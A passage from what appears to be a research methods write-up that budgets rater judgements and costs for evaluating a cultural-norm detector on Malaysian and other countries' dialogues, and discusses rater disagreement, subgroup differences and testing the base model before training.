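The example needs about 24,000 judgements, if five people label each dialogue every time:

| Task | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Label 300 home dialogues | 1,500 |
| Label 300 Malaysian dialogues, with two groups of raters | 3,000 |
| Label the English versions | 1,500 |
| Relabel the home dialogues in 2026 | 1,500 |
| Label the Malaysian dialogues in eleven other countries | 16,500 |

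This comes to 800 hours and $16,000 at two minutes per judgement and $20 an hour, the rate Lee and colleagues paid. Writing, translation, recruitment and labelling the anchors would add to that. Having raters in all twelve countries label 300 dialogues from each country would take 216,000 judgements and cost about $144,000. The team could save most of this by first having two people per country screen the dialogues, then collecting more labels only where countries seem to differ.

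Researchers have often saved money on local raters. Rao and colleagues, for example, had people check only 300 of their roughly 2,600 stories. The stories covered 75 countries, but the checkers came from the United States, Mexico and India. They saw the documented norms, so they could tell whether a story matched its source, but most could not have known whether the source was right about the country.

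### What it still misses

The procedure gives each dialogue one correct label per society, although people there may disagree. If six in ten Malaysians think a remark breaks a norm, the team will use the majority label and mark a detector wrong for accepting the remark, even though the other four would agree with the detector. Recording the share of raters who chose each label partly solves this, because the team can then test whether the detector is less certain where people are divided.

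Shares still don't show who disagrees. Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians may judge the same apology differently, as may people of 25 and 60. Testing for a ten-point drop in each group would again take about 293 dialogues per group and enough raters from each, who are difficult to recruit. JuICE found its raters mainly through universities and an online platform, and notes that younger, more educated people may be overrepresented.

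Telling the detector which group a speaker belongs to, such as "Malaysian Chinese", could make matters worse by replacing one national stereotype with several narrower ones. Chen and colleagues found that models greatly overstate how much identity shapes people's views. Americans' political leanings explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the answers models gave on their behalf.

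The underlying model's original training data probably includes a lot about Malaysia, so the team should also test the model before training it on any of the dialogues. If it already scores 70% on the Malaysian dialogues, a score of 70% after training on the other eleven countries' dialogues shows no improvement.
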